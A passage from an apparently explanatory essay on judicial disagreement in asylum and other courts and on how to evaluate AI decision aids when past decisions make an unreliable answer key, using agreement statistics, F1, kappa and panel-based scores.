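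One way to narrow the range is to divide the claims into groups, for example by country or legal ground, and calculate the limits for each group. Fischman shows that this never widens the range. *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* does this with a statistical model, using claims filed between 2007 and 2014 that went to sixteen courts after an asylum officer had declined to grant them. The model uses the applicant's nationality, language, filing date and other information to estimate how likely the assigned judge was to grant the claim, and how likely another judge sitting the same day would have been to grant it.

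Judges are estimated to agree on between 62.7 and 88.4 per cent of claims, and so to disagree on 11.6 to 37.3 per cent. The paper's preferred figure is 78.2 per cent agreement, slightly more than in a court where seven of every eight judges would decide any given claim the same way. The paper concludes that *Refugee Roulette* and the government's auditors confused gaps in grant rates with disagreement and gave an exaggerated picture of the courts.

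The criticism is partly right, since grant rates alone are consistent with a wide range of disagreement. But the reassuring figure of 78.2 per cent depends on two assumptions about evidence that the database doesn't record, such as how convincing the applicant was. The first is that whatever unrecorded evidence makes one judge more likely to grant a claim also makes the others more likely to grant it. The second is that this evidence increases agreement between judges as much as the recorded information does. The first assumption is doubtful for someone like Mariam, because some judges insist on documents where others accept credible testimony alone.

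Judges in a court that grants few claims will also agree often by chance. In Los Angeles, 8.8 per cent of these claims ended in asylum. If each judge there had granted 8.8 per cent of claims at random, two judges would still have agreed about 84 per cent of the time. The paper counts every outcome other than a grant as the same result, so two judges who would both have seen a claim withdrawn count as agreeing about it. Across all the courts, judges granted 29.6 per cent of the claims and denied only 10.3 per cent, while applicants withdrew or abandoned others and the courts closed many for other reasons.

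New York is the best place to look for real agreement, because its judges granted 55.8 per cent of these claims and the result was therefore in doubt. If the unrecorded evidence did nothing to align their decisions, the judges disagreed on about 40 per cent of the claims, which is well inside the range that Fischman found for Chinese claims in the same court.

### Two judges on the same Canadian appeal

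Norris (2017), in *Judicial Errors*, studied a court in which two judges could consider the same case. Between 1995 and 2012, people whom Canada's Immigration and Refugee Board had refused could appeal only to the Federal Court. One judge first decided whether the appeal was arguable. If it was not, the appeal ended. If it was, a judge, usually a different one, held a hearing at which lawyers for both sides argued but introduced no new evidence. The court assigned judges almost at random at both stages.

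Second-stage results reveal disagreement between first-stage judges that their approval rates do not. Suppose two first-stage judges, Adams and Brown, each let 20 of every 100 appeals through. At the hearings, 12 of Adams's 20 succeed but only 6 of Brown's. Because the two had equally strong caseloads, we can treat these figures as what each would do with the same 100 appeals. Among the appeals that would succeed at a hearing, Adams lets through at least 6 that Brown would stop. Among those that would fail, Adams lets through 8 and Brown 14, so Brown lets through at least 6 that Adams would stop. They therefore disagree about at least 12 per cent of appeals, although their approval rates alone are consistent with no disagreement.

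This calculation works even if the judges at the hearings are wrong, as long as they would treat an appeal the same way no matter who had let it through.

The 2017 version of the study adds a model in which each appeal has a strength, and each judge perceives that strength with some random error and has a threshold for approval. A judge is consistent if the error is small. On this model, judges who approve equal shares of appeals still disagree on 13.2 per cent of them, and a colleague of equal severity would reject 57.6 per cent of the appeals that the average judge approves.

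A later version replaces these estimates with limits that do not depend on the shape of the judges' errors. It finds that judges disagree on at least 17 per cent of appeals, whereas existing methods could establish a minimum of only about 7 per cent. Seventeen per cent is large relative to the average approval rate of 14 per cent. If two judges each approved 14 appeals in a hundred and disagreed about 17, each would reject more than half of the appeals the other approved.

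The later version also tests monotonicity, the assumption that judges rank cases alike, and rejects it. Strict judges in this court would approve some appeals that more generous colleagues would refuse. If American immigration judges are similar, the lower limits that researchers calculate from their grant rates understate the disagreement. The result also matters for the many economics studies that treat the random assignment of a harsh or lenient judge as an experiment to measure, for example, how prison affects later employment. These studies usually assume that a lenient judge would release everyone whom a harsh judge would release, and their estimates can be biased when judges rank cases differently.

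Rejecting monotonicity does not by itself refute the milder assumption in *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents*, because two judges may agree completely about what makes a claim stronger and still misread different files.

Norris does suspect misreading. Judges became much more consistent during their first year and kept improving for at least ten years. Heavy workloads made them less consistent in their first five years but had no effect on experienced judges. Judges appointed after a 1988 reform, which gave a committee of legal experts a veto over candidates, were also more consistent. These patterns are easier to explain if some of the disagreement is error than if the law simply left the cases open. They aren't conclusive, because a new judge may also become more consistent by picking up the court's habits, good or bad.

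Refugee lawyers Norris surveyed tended to rate the consistent judges more highly, which is some evidence that the measure captures competence. But lawyers who appear in a court every week may share its judges' habits.

These disagreements harm people whose appeals never reach a hearing. Norris estimates that if every applicant had received a hearing, 19.4 per cent of the Board's refusals would have been overturned, compared with about 6 per cent under the actual system. The difference is about 7,700 families over the period.

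Norris's title calls the inconsistent decisions errors, but they are measured against other judges' behaviour. Suppose most of the court believes that a person in real danger flees at once, and one judge knows the research that casts doubt on this. That judge will rightly approve appeals that colleagues go on to reject, and will look inconsistent as a result. The method also doesn't identify which particular decisions are wrong. If one judge would stop Mariam's appeal and another would let it through, a researcher can add the case to the total without knowing which judge made the mistake.

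Norris also recalls an older experiment that avoids the problem of unseen decisions. In 1974, Partridge and Eldridge gave fifty US federal judges identical criminal cases and asked what sentences they would impose. The sentences varied widely, and consistently harsh or lenient judges accounted for only a small part of the variation. Asylum researchers could do the same with old files. Fischman sets out the usual objection that a judge answering a questionnaire hears no advocates, writes no opinion and does not send anyone back to their country.

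### What agreement implies about accuracy

High agreement looks like evidence that judges are getting cases right. How good that evidence is depends on whether they make the same mistakes.

Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, uses agreement between judges and juries to estimate how often verdicts in American criminal trials are correct. Researchers had asked the judges in 290 trials what verdict they would have given, and it matched the jury's in 77 per cent. Suppose judge and jury are each right with probability *a* and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². Setting this equal to 0.77 gives *a* = 0.87 or *a* = 0.13. There are two solutions because a judge and jury who are usually wrong can agree as often as a pair who are usually right.

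Spencer takes the higher answer and argues that it is probably still too high. The judge and the jury hear the same evidence and face the same local pressures, so they will tend to make the same mistakes, which raises their agreement but not their accuracy. The 87 per cent is therefore an upper limit on the juries' accuracy in these trials, provided that judges are on average at least as accurate as juries. The trials came from four places and were not a representative sample, so the limit doesn't carry over to American juries in general.

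Agreement rates alone could not show which way the juries erred, so Spencer needed stronger assumptions and a rating of the strength of the evidence in each case. Under the resulting model, the estimated chance that a jury convicts an innocent defendant is 25 per cent, with a standard error of 7 points, and the estimated chance that it acquits a guilty one is 14 per cent.

Applying Spencer's formula to the immigration courts' 78.2 per cent agreement gives a ceiling on accuracy of about 88 per cent for claims with one right answer. This estimate is rough because of how the 78.2 per cent arose. Actual accuracy could be well below the ceiling, because judges may share mistaken ideas about memory, fear or conditions in a particular country.

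A verdict can also be "right" in two senses, by fitting the evidence or by fitting what really happened, and Spencer's ceiling applies to either. In Mariam's case the two could easily differ. A judge might follow the law faithfully in refusing a claim that Mariam can't support, and still send her back to the police who beat her.

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, asks what a tester can conclude with no answer key and no assumptions about independence. Suppose an adjudicator decides ten claims, granting four and refusing six. A score sheet would list how many claims deserved to succeed, how many of those the adjudicator granted, and how many of the others the adjudicator refused. Before the test, 286 score sheets are possible. Once the tester sees four grants and six refusals, only 35 remain, but they still range from no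 correct decisions to ten.

A second adjudicator helps a tester detect mistakes only by disagreeing with the first. If the second grants seven of the same ten claims, the two must disagree on at least three. If each claim has a right answer, they have made at least three mistakes between them, so at least one of them has made two or more. A tester who requires both to be 90 per cent accurate knows that at least one has failed, but not which. If the two had given the same ten answers, the tester could not have ruled out any score. Corrada-Emmanuel uses this logic to build alarms for AI models that grade other models' work. Such an alarm can show that at least one grader is below the required standard, but graders may also be below it when the alarm does not go off.

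The answer key may also contain errors. In MT-Bench, a test in which people and AI models choose the better of two chatbot answers or call a tie, human judgments agree about 80 per cent of the time. If every comparison has a correct result, at least a tenth of the human judgments must be wrong on average, and a key based on one expert's choices will include that expert's mistakes. An asylum authority that uses past decisions as its key has the same problem. When an aid contradicts one of those decisions on a claim with one right answer, either the aid or the adjudicator is wrong, but the evaluation will count the disagreement as the aid's error.

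## Why past decisions are a poor answer key

Scoring an aid against past decisions measures how often it agrees with them, and a more accurate aid may agree less often. Suppose every claim has one right answer, grant or deny. Suppose also that the aid is right with probability *a*, the recorded decision is right with probability *q*, and their errors are independent. The two match when both are right or both are wrong, so, as in Spencer's jury calculation, they match with probability *aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*).

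If the aid is right about 90 per cent of claims, the adjudicators were right about 80 per cent, and their errors are independent, then both are right about 72 per cent and both are wrong about 2 per cent. The aid therefore scores 74 per cent when it is marked against the past decisions. A perfect aid would score 80 per cent, and a model that reproduced every past decision, including the mistakes, would score 100 per cent.

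A model can score better against past decisions by repeating even some of their mistakes. Suppose adjudicators decided 20 of 100 claims wrongly. A model that repeats ten of those mistakes and adds ten of its own decides 80 claims correctly. It also matches the past decisions on 80 claims, 70 of them right and ten wrong. An aid that decided every claim correctly would match on 80 too.

Errors in the key also make good and bad aids look more alike:

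| Share of recorded decisions that are right | Score of an aid that is 90% accurate | Score of an aid that is 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 70% |
| 90% | 82% | 66% |
| 80% | 74% | 62% |
| 60% | 58% | 54% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

Nobody knows *q* for asylum decisions, so an evaluator can't work back from the score to the aid's accuracy. A score of 74 per cent fits a 90 per cent accurate aid and an 80 per cent accurate record, or the reverse. The calculation also requires the aid's errors to be independent of the record's, which is unlikely if the aid learned from the same adjudicators' decisions. Appeal results exist only for people who appealed (a form of selective labels), so they don't solve the problem.

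### Random mistakes and shared ones

A model trained on flawed decisions can be more accurate than the people who made them. Suppose a thousand claims look just like Mariam's, all of them should succeed, and adjudicators carelessly refuse one in five. A model trained on those 800 grants and 200 refusals predicts a grant every time, so it repeats none of the careless refusals.

Now suppose that 600 of the thousand claims went to adjudicators who believe that a person in real danger flees at once, and who refused them because the claimants had stayed at home for two months. Trained on 600 refusals and 400 grants, the model predicts a refusal every time. The adjudicators were wrong about 60 per cent of these claims, but the model is wrong about all of them. If it reported a probability instead, it would give Mariam a 40 per cent chance of being granted asylum. That number describes how adjudicators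 have treated people like her, but an official could easily mistake it for an estimate of how strong her claim is.

### The score for denying everyone

A rule that denied every asylum claim would have matched about 94 per cent of US immigration judges' decisions in June 2026.

A model that distinguishes between claims can get the same score as that rule. If judges grant six of 100 claims and the model recommends granting twelve, including those six, it disagrees with the judges about the other six and also scores 94 per cent.

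Researchers often compare such systems using F1, which combines precision and recall. Here, precision is the share of the model's recommended grants that the judges also granted, and recall is the share of the judges' grants that the model also recommended. F1 is twice the product of the two divided by their sum. The model's precision on grants is 50 per cent and its recall is 100 per cent, so its F1 is 67 per cent. The deny-everything rule recommends no grants, so its F1 is zero. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each outcome, so a rare outcome counts as much as a common one. The model's macro-F1 is about 82 per cent and the rule's is about 48 per cent.

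F1 reveals the rule's weakness, but it still counts the judges' decisions as correct. If the six extra claims were strong and judges had wrongly denied them, finding them would lower the model's score.

### Early forecasts of asylum decisions

In *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions*, Dunn, Sagun and colleagues (2017) trained a model on 482,000 records from the US immigration courts, using only information available when a case opened, and tested it on another 120,500. Judges had granted 35 per cent of the claims, so predicting denial every time would have been 65 per cent accurate. The model was 71 per cent accurate when given only the judge's identity, 76 per cent when the applicant's nationality was added, and 82 per cent with everything else, such as the court, the date and whether the applicant had a lawyer. The abstract gives 80 per cent for judge and nationality alone, but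 the paper's results give 76.

Dunn and colleagues also found that the most predictable judges held fewer hearings before deciding, and suggest that some of them make snap judgments. That is possible, but a judge who denies almost every claim is easy to predict no matter how carefully they listen. The records leave out most of the evidence, so they can't show whether a predictable judge ignored it.

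A forecast like this could help Mariam's lawyer, who needs to know how a particular judge is likely to rule. It would be of little use to the judge, who would learn only how they usually decide cases from Mariam's country.

Forecasts made with later information still did not depend mainly on the merits. Chen and Eagel (2017), in *Can Machine Learning Help Predict the Outcome of Asylum Adjudications*, used everything in their data up to the date of the decision and classified 82 per cent of cases correctly by 2013. Their model relied mostly on recent trends in decisions and on the judge's characteristics. Case information, news events and information about the court together accounted for only about a third of its predictions.

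### When the judges or the rules change

An aid's score can fall sharply even if neither the aid nor the claims have changed. Suppose a developer trains a model on decisions from August 2024, when judges granted about 38 per cent of claims, and an evaluator scores it against decisions from June 2026, when they granted about 6 per cent. If the model still recommends granting 38 per cent, it must disagree with the judges on at least 32 per cent of claims, so it can agree with them on at most 68 per cent.

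Retraining the model on the 2026 decisions would raise its score. But it might then recommend refusing people whom the same courts would have protected two years earlier. The decisions don't show which group of judges was closer to the right answer.

A change in the law creates a different problem, because decisions that were correct when judges made them may now be wrong. For example, a model trained on every US asylum decision about domestic violence since 2014 learns a mixture of contradictory rules. The developer can discard the older decisions, but that leaves fewer examples to train on.

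Conditions abroad change too. The slides for *Machine Prediction of Appeal Success in US Asylum Courts* describe a model retrained every year on all decisions up to 31 December and tested on those from the next twelve months. Its performance dipped in the mid-2000s. Applicants from Congo in one New York court accounted for 40 per cent of the misclassifications, and the slides note that the Second Congo War had ended in 2003. The model may have kept predicting wartime results after judges had started treating these claims differently. Annual retraining would correct this only slowly, because each year's decisions were added to a much larger stock of old ones.

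### Learning the judge

In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) tested whether models can learn the habits of individual judges, using 18,937 French appeal rulings on whether a child should live with the mother, the father or each in turn after the parents separate. Judges chose the mother in 67 per cent of the rulings and ordered shared custody in about 10 per cent. French law lists factors for judges to consider but doesn't rank them, which leaves judges a lot of discretion.

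A language model extracted the facts of each case, such as what each parent had asked for. Zambrano then trained a specialist model for each of the 13 judges with the most rulings, and a general model on 11,975 rulings by the other judges. Profiling named judges is a crime in France, so Zambrano replaced their names with pseudonyms.

The best specialist model, built for a single judge, reached a macro-F1 of 92.85 per cent, against 82.63 for the best general model. The two scores come from different algorithms and different test cases, so the ten-point gap is not a like-for-like comparison. The specialist got 60 of its 63 test rulings right. Only seven of the 63 ordered shared custody, but that outcome determines a third of the score. If the model had misclassified one of those seven as a ruling in the mother's favour, its score would have dropped to about 90. In a second run, which balanced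 the training data differently, the general model scored higher than this judge's specialist on the same 63 rulings, by 88.59 to 86.54.

Zambrano also ran a fairer comparison, which tested each specialist and the general model on the same judge's rulings and used the same algorithm for both. The specialists scored higher in 31 of these 39 tests, including all 13 that used random forests, a method that combines many decision trees. Their average lead in those 13 was about five points. This is decent evidence that the rulings contain patterns that the general model misses.

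It is weaker evidence that the patterns belong to the judges. Most of the 13 judges sat in one city, so a specialist model may have learned the customs of a court or the circumstances of local families. Siblings are another difficulty because each child has a separate ruling, and the 18,937 rulings come from only 10,306 cases. Zambrano set aside 20 per cent of each judge's rulings for testing but doesn't mention keeping siblings together. If a specialist was trained on one child's ruling and tested on a sibling's, its training data practically contained the answer. The general model had no such advantage on that judge's cases.

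Even if the whole gap were due to the judges, it would show only that specialists are better at imitating them. It would not show whether any judge was right, or how often two judges would disagree about the same child.

The study also shows that an evaluator who looked only at the score would see no harm in a custody aid that ignored abuse. When Zambrano removed all the information about parents' behaviour, including abuse and neglect, the general random-forest model's F1 rose from 79 to 80 per cent. Removing the parents' requests and the child's wishes cut it to 61 per cent. Leaving out abuse probably made little difference partly because the records mention abuse by the father in only about 7 per cent of rulings, so mistakes about it hardly affect the average. The language model may also have extracted the facts about behaviour badly. Zambrano checked only its extraction of outcomes against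 hand-labelled rulings.

Asylum models also tend to rely on information with little bearing on the legal test. Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta (2025), in *When Fairness Isn't Statistical*, applied three common machine-learning methods to more than 59,000 Canadian refugee decisions. The methods gave different and sometimes contradictory results, and the predictive models often depended more on context and procedure than on legal features. According to Zambrano's account of the study, credibility and the grounds of persecution mattered less than the hearing date or the judge. When Barale and colleagues limited the data to six judges with extremely high or low grant rates, the model's F1 rose from 89.8 to 93.8 per cent. The score improved because those judges were easier to predict, not because the model had become better at refugee law.

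Some models also score highly simply because the text they are given reveals the decision. Zambrano suspects this of earlier models that matched up to 98.6 per cent of decisions by France's Court of Cassation. That court introduces an appellant's argument with one stock phrase when it rejects the appeal and a slightly different one when it allows it, so a model can predict the result from the phrase alone. The wording of asylum decisions can reveal the result too. An adjudicator who disbelieves Mariam may write that she "alleges" a beating, while one who believes her may write that the police beat her. In a position paper on AI in law, Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan describe the prediction of court decisions as inaccurate, hard to evaluate and prone to common machine-learning errors.

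### When the experts who write the key disagree

Asylum records don't show which decisions other adjudicators would have disputed, but radiology has data that show where doctors disagree. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had each labelled for nine findings, with the majority's label as the answer key. The study compared three other radiologists with several Gemini and GPT models, separating the labels on which all five had agreed from those on which they had split three to two.

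The three radiologists matched the key about 95 per cent of the time on the unanimous labels and about 63 per cent of the time on the three-to-two splits, not far above the 50 per cent expected from a coin toss. The lower figure is roughly what would be expected if a new radiologist sides with the majority about as often as the original five did.

The comparison with the models also changed. One of the nine findings was whether the image showed a support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker. Where the five had agreed, the radiologists' F1 was 98 per cent, and Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 were more than 22 points behind. Where the five had split, the radiologists' F1 fell to 72 per cent, while the models averaged about 76. An evaluator with only the disputed images would conclude that the models were slightly better than doctors at spotting these devices. Earlier studies that pooled all the images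 had reported that a model performed at expert level on this dataset, with an F1 of 60 per cent compared with 62 for radiologists.

Everyone's F1 is lower when a finding is rare, even if the labels are fairly reliable. If one image in a hundred shows a disease, and an expert agrees with the majority label 90 per cent of the time, most of the expert's positive calls will be false alarms. Elangovan and colleagues calculate an expected precision of 8 per cent and an F1 of 15 per cent in this case. The same would apply to grants in a court that hardly ever grants asylum.

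Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement among human raters. To do this for asylum, an authority would have to pay several adjudicators to decide the same files. The comparison between aids would be clearest on the files where all the adjudicators agreed. But adjudicators need the least help with those claims, and even a unanimous decision may be wrong.

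### Using old decisions to find unusual ones

Past decisions are still an asylum system's largest store of expert judgment, and there is a good argument for using them. If nine judges each have an 80 per cent chance of deciding a claim correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 98 per cent of the time. A model trained on thousands of decisions can estimate how that majority would decide, even though only one judge hears each claim.

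*Statistical Precedent* (Copus, 2020) proposes that the US federal appeals courts use such estimates to decide which cases deserve more attention, and leaves the decisions to judges. A model trained on a court's past decisions estimates how often the court has reversed similar cases. Copus defines a decision's "degree of error" as the share of possible panels of judges that would reverse it if they considered it carefully. If a panel reverses a ruling that only 10 per cent of panels would reverse, the panel's decision has a 90 per cent degree of error. The court would flag that decision and circulate it to other judges, who could comment or ask for a rehearing. Cases on which panels would split about evenly would be good candidates for a published opinion that clarifies the law.

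This avoids some of the trouble with an answer key. Suppose the model estimates that nine in ten judges would grant Mariam's claim, but her judge refuses it, so the system flags the refusal. Even if this flag is wrong, flagging is useful if flagged refusals contain more mistakes than refusals picked at random, and a second judge can look for those mistakes in the file.

Copus built a model from the 1996–2010 civil decisions of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and applied it to cases from 2011 and 2012. The data excluded appeals from government agencies' decisions, and therefore asylum appeals from the Board of Immigration Appeals. Decisions with a high estimated degree of error were more likely to have a dissent, to fare badly on further appeal and to attract criticism in later opinions. The model therefore found decisions that other judges considered doubtful,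 but those judges may overlook the same things as the first panel.

The arithmetic that favours the majority counts against it when each judge is more likely to be wrong than right. If each of the nine judges has a 40 per cent chance of being right about a certain kind of claim, the majority will be right 27 per cent of the time. Copus concedes that the idea loses much of its appeal for anyone who doubts the judges' collective judgment. *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* acknowledges that any comparison with peers has the same limit, because it can't detect discrimination if everyone discriminates in the same way.

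Another weakness is that the definition refers to what panels would do after careful thought, while the model learns from what they did. Copus starts from the premise that overworked judges don't give every case careful thought, and cites evidence that two appeals courts reversed fewer civil rulings when immigration appeals flooded in. In a model trained on decisions from that period, the lower reversal rate would count as the courts' considered view.

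In today's immigration courts, the flags would also fall mostly on grants. In a court that denies 94 per cent of claims, a model that knows little about the evidence will rate nearly every grant as unusual and nearly every refusal as normal. Reviewers would then spend their time re-examining the few claims that succeeded. An authority could prevent this by reviewing a fixed number of the most unusual refusals for every unusual grant. Reviewers would still have to decide each claim on its evidence, because a flag shows only that most judges would probably have decided differently.

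## Testing an aid without an answer key

An evaluator can check a summary of Mariam's interview against the transcript and see that it left out the second police visit to her mother, without knowing whether Mariam deserves asylum. Other parts of an aid's work are harder to test. Evaluators have six methods available. They can compare the aid's output with the file, with adjudicators' opinions (in three different ways), with the aid's own output on an altered file, or with the results of appeals and internal reviews.

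### What the file can settle

To test a summary, an evaluator needs the transcript or recording of the interview. Before seeing the summary, a reviewer lists the facts a caseworker would need: the eleven days in detention, the beating, the strike, both visits to the mother's house, the union card. The reviewer then marks each fact as kept, altered or missing, and looks for anything in the summary that the transcript doesn't support. For a search tool, the reviewer compares each quotation with the country report it came from and looks for relevant passages the tool missed. Matters of judgment, such as whether the summary makes Mariam sound evasive, get a separate score.

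An overall percentage can hide the worst failures. If the transcript contains 40 facts and the summary keeps 38, it scores 95 per cent, even if the two missing facts are the visits to her mother. So the reviewer has to mark the critical facts in advance and report separately how many of them the summary keeps.

This is slow work, and an authority will be tempted to give it to a second language model. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on such grading models in medicine, where software now drafts notes of consultations. Across eight designs, the graders were good at detecting added or altered content. But when researchers removed a fact from a note, the graders could tell it from the intact version little better than chance. Instructing them to check for completeness did not solve this. Requiring them to look in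 the note for each fact in the transcript helped, but only partly.

Graders' results also depend on their instructions. In an audit of three commercial note-writing systems, changing only the instruction raised the share of suspected errors that the grader confirmed from 9.3 to 79.0 per cent. A supplier's report that an automatic grader found few errors therefore means little unless it includes the exact instruction and model version.

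Language models can do well at extracting facts from legal documents. *Gender, Sexual Orientation, and the One-Year Refugee Bar* (2026), a study of a Canadian time limit on refugee claims, used them to classify 600 Federal Court decisions, and checked the results both by measuring how often the models agreed with each other and by human review. Forty-five decisions were not refugee cases. Of the other 555, the process classified 46 claims as late, 337 as in time and 172 as unclear. The study concludes that language models can now extract such information reliably, provided that people test the results. The "unclear" option matters because without it the models would have had to guess in 31 per cent of the refugee cases.

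A court decision is easier to process than an asylum interview because a judge has already put the facts in order. Agreement between models is also weak evidence that they are right. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a test of a paediatric support system in which the model graders agreed with one another more than with physicians.

Checking an aid against the file can't show whether Mariam should win or whether the transcript is accurate. The interpreter may have said nine days when Mariam said eleven. Reviewers can also disagree about which errors matter. In an audit of 124 urology consultations, three specialists worked from identical transcripts and guidelines, but their agreement about which of an AI auditor's warnings mattered was only slight to fair.

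### Giving several adjudicators the same files

If an aid recommends a result or rates the strength of a claim, an evaluator can compare it with several adjudicators who have decided the same files. The adjudicators must work alone and without seeing the aid's output. The evaluator first measures how often they agree with one another and then how often the aid agrees with them. If the aid matches an adjudicator on 75 per cent of files, the evaluator needs the first figure to tell whether a typical colleague would match that adjudicator more or less often.

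For *Explaining Inequality in the Implementation of Asylum Law*, Mascini gave 98 Dutch caseworkers the same invented application in 2002. Mascini based its contents on real files and news reports, printed it on ministry paper and asked the caseworkers not to discuss it. They differed in how much of the information they accepted without further checks, and in their final decisions. Mascini linked these differences to work pressure, reputation, political opinions, professional background and how the caseworkers saw their role.

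The caseworkers' rate of disagreement would not be a fair estimate for Dutch asylum claims as a whole. Mascini wanted to find out why caseworkers differ, and so chose an unaccompanied teenager whose case fell under rules that left a lot of discretion. A test of an aid needs a random sample of real files, and enough of them to limit sampling error. With 200 files, an agreement rate of 75 per cent has a margin of error of about 6 points either way.

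The simplest agreement rate is misleading when nearly every claim gets the same result. Suppose an adjudicator and an aid each consider 100 files:

| | Adjudicator grants | Adjudicator refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Aid recommends granting | 5 | 5 |
| Aid recommends refusing | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 files. But both favour granting 10 per cent of claims, and if each had picked its ten at random, they would still have agreed on about 82 files. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

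κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. If both had favoured granting half the claims and still agreed on 90, kappa would have been 0.8. Kappa depends on the grant rate, so an evaluator should compare the aid's kappa only with the adjudicators' kappa on the same files.

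Two other figures show where the disagreements are. Positive percent agreement, another name for recall on grants, is 50 per cent, because the aid recommended granting 5 of the 10 claims the adjudicator granted. Negative percent agreement is the same measure for refusals. It is 94 per cent, because the aid recommended refusing 85 of the 90 claims the adjudicator refused. Doctors would call these figures sensitivity and specificity if the adjudicator's answers were known to be correct. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend the agreement terms when the human ratings are only a comparison.

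Evaluators often combine a panel's answers into a majority view, which can make an aid look more accurate than the adjudicators when it isn't. Suppose three adjudicators and an aid each decide 80 per cent of claims correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Any two of the adjudicators will agree on 68 per cent of claims, but the aid will agree with the majority of the three on about 74 per cent. A fair test compares the aid with one adjudicator at a time.

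The developer can also spoil the test by adjusting the aid until it scores well on the panel's files. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend keeping a set of cases sealed until the final comparison. They also want reviewers to examine a random sample of cases on which the grader and the clinicians agreed, because both may have made the same mistake. This review won't expose a mistaken belief, such as the belief that a person in real danger flees at once, if the reviewers hold it too.

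### Scoring an aid against the spread of opinion

An evaluator can turn the comparison with a panel into a single score, as *How to Evaluate Medical AI* (Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues, 2025) did for diagnosis. Seven resident physicians and several language models each read 360 staged conversations between a doctor and a patient and proposed three diagnoses per conversation. A separate program checked whether differently worded diagnoses meant the same thing.

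Their basic measure is the model's average agreement with the experts divided by the experts' average agreement with one another. A score above 1 means the model agrees with the experts more than they agree with each other. They calculate it once for recall, which measures whether two lists share any diagnosis, and once for precision, which counts how many pairs of diagnoses match.

They also offer an optimistic version, which divides the model's agreement with its closest expert by the lowest agreement between any two experts. A setting called hardness, *H*, moves between the two:

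score = [(1 − *H*) × model's highest agreement + *H* × model's average agreement] / [(1 − *H*) × experts' lowest agreement + *H* × experts' average agreement]

Suppose three adjudicators agree with one another on 60, 70 and 80 per cent of files, and an aid agrees with them on 65, 70 and 75 per cent. With *H* at 1, the aid scores 70/70, or 1. With *H* at 0, it scores 75/60, or 1.25. A supplier could report only the 1.25.

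In the medical test, DeepSeek-V3 scored highest, though its lead over GPT-4o and GigaChat-Max was negligible. Two other models scored below 1 even on the optimistic version of recall. Kopanichuk and colleagues conclude that the best models matched or exceeded the experts' consistency with one another.

That score measures consistency, and a poor panel makes a high score easier to achieve. Suppose the panel gains a fourth adjudicator who decides by tossing a coin and so agrees with everyone, including the aid, half the time. The aid's average agreement falls to 65 per cent and the adjudicators' to 60, so the aid's score rises from 1 to 1.08, or from 1.25 to 1.5 on the optimistic version, although the aid hasn't changed. An evaluator should therefore publish the agreement rates next to the score and check whether removing any one adjudicator changes the result.

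### Allowing more than one acceptable answer

Both panel methods described so far make each adjudicator choose one answer, even when they think either result would be reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that forcing a choice can lead an evaluator to pick the wrong system. It compares forced choice, in which a rater picks one option, with a response set, in which the rater ticks every reasonable option.

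Suppose only one result is reasonable in 60 of 100 asylum files, while granting and refusing are both reasonable in the other 40. When forced to choose, the adjudicators refuse all 40. Aid A gets the 60 clear files right and recommends granting the 40 open ones. Aid B gets only 50 of the clear files right but recommends refusing the open ones. If the evaluator counts matches with the adjudicators' forced choices, A scores 60 and B scores 90. If the evaluator accepts any answer that the adjudicators consider reasonable, A scores 100 and B scores 90. B is the worse aid, but it scores higher on the first test because it refuses the open files, as the adjudicators did.

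Guerdan and colleagues separate three reasons why human ratings vary. Raters may interpret the task differently, make careless mistakes, or see two reasonable options and have to choose one. In an experiment, the researchers used five commercial language models to rate whether online comments were toxic. The model that the usual methods selected performed 34 per cent worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable ratings. Rating toxicity is very different from applying refugee law, but the problem comes from making raters choose one option, so an asylum panel that had to answer "grant" or "refuse" would have it too.

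An evaluator could ask each adjudicator how they would decide a file and whether a reasonable colleague could decide it the other way. The evaluator could use the second answers to estimate how many files adjudicators think could reasonably be decided either way, which Fischman could not learn from grant rates.

But if adjudicators call every file open, no aid can fail the test. An aid could also get full marks while recommending refusal on every open file. So the evaluator should report how often the aid recommends each result on the open files.

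### When experts disagree on principle

Allowing two answers makes sense only if some disagreements are legitimate. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* that many are, and that averaging experts' ratings erases them. In their study, three psychiatrists used the same instructions to rate, on eight factors, 360 AI responses to invented messages from people with mental health problems.

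The three psychiatrists' ratings had poor reliability, as measured by the intraclass correlation. This is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that reflects differences between the responses rather than between the raters. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and researchers usually want at least 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a bad response could do the most damage. In interviews, each described a different approach: one put safety first, another wanted to keep the person engaged, and the third stressed cultural background. If one psychiatrist rates a response 1 out of 5 and another rates it 5, the average of 3 reflects neither psychiatrist's judgment.

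The numbers show that the three psychiatrists disagreed, but the evidence that they disagreed on principle is weaker. Experts can rate by feel and then construct a coherent philosophy to explain their ratings, and a coherent philosophy can still be wrong. The correlation would also be low if most of the responses were about equally good, because the psychiatrists would have little real difference to detect.

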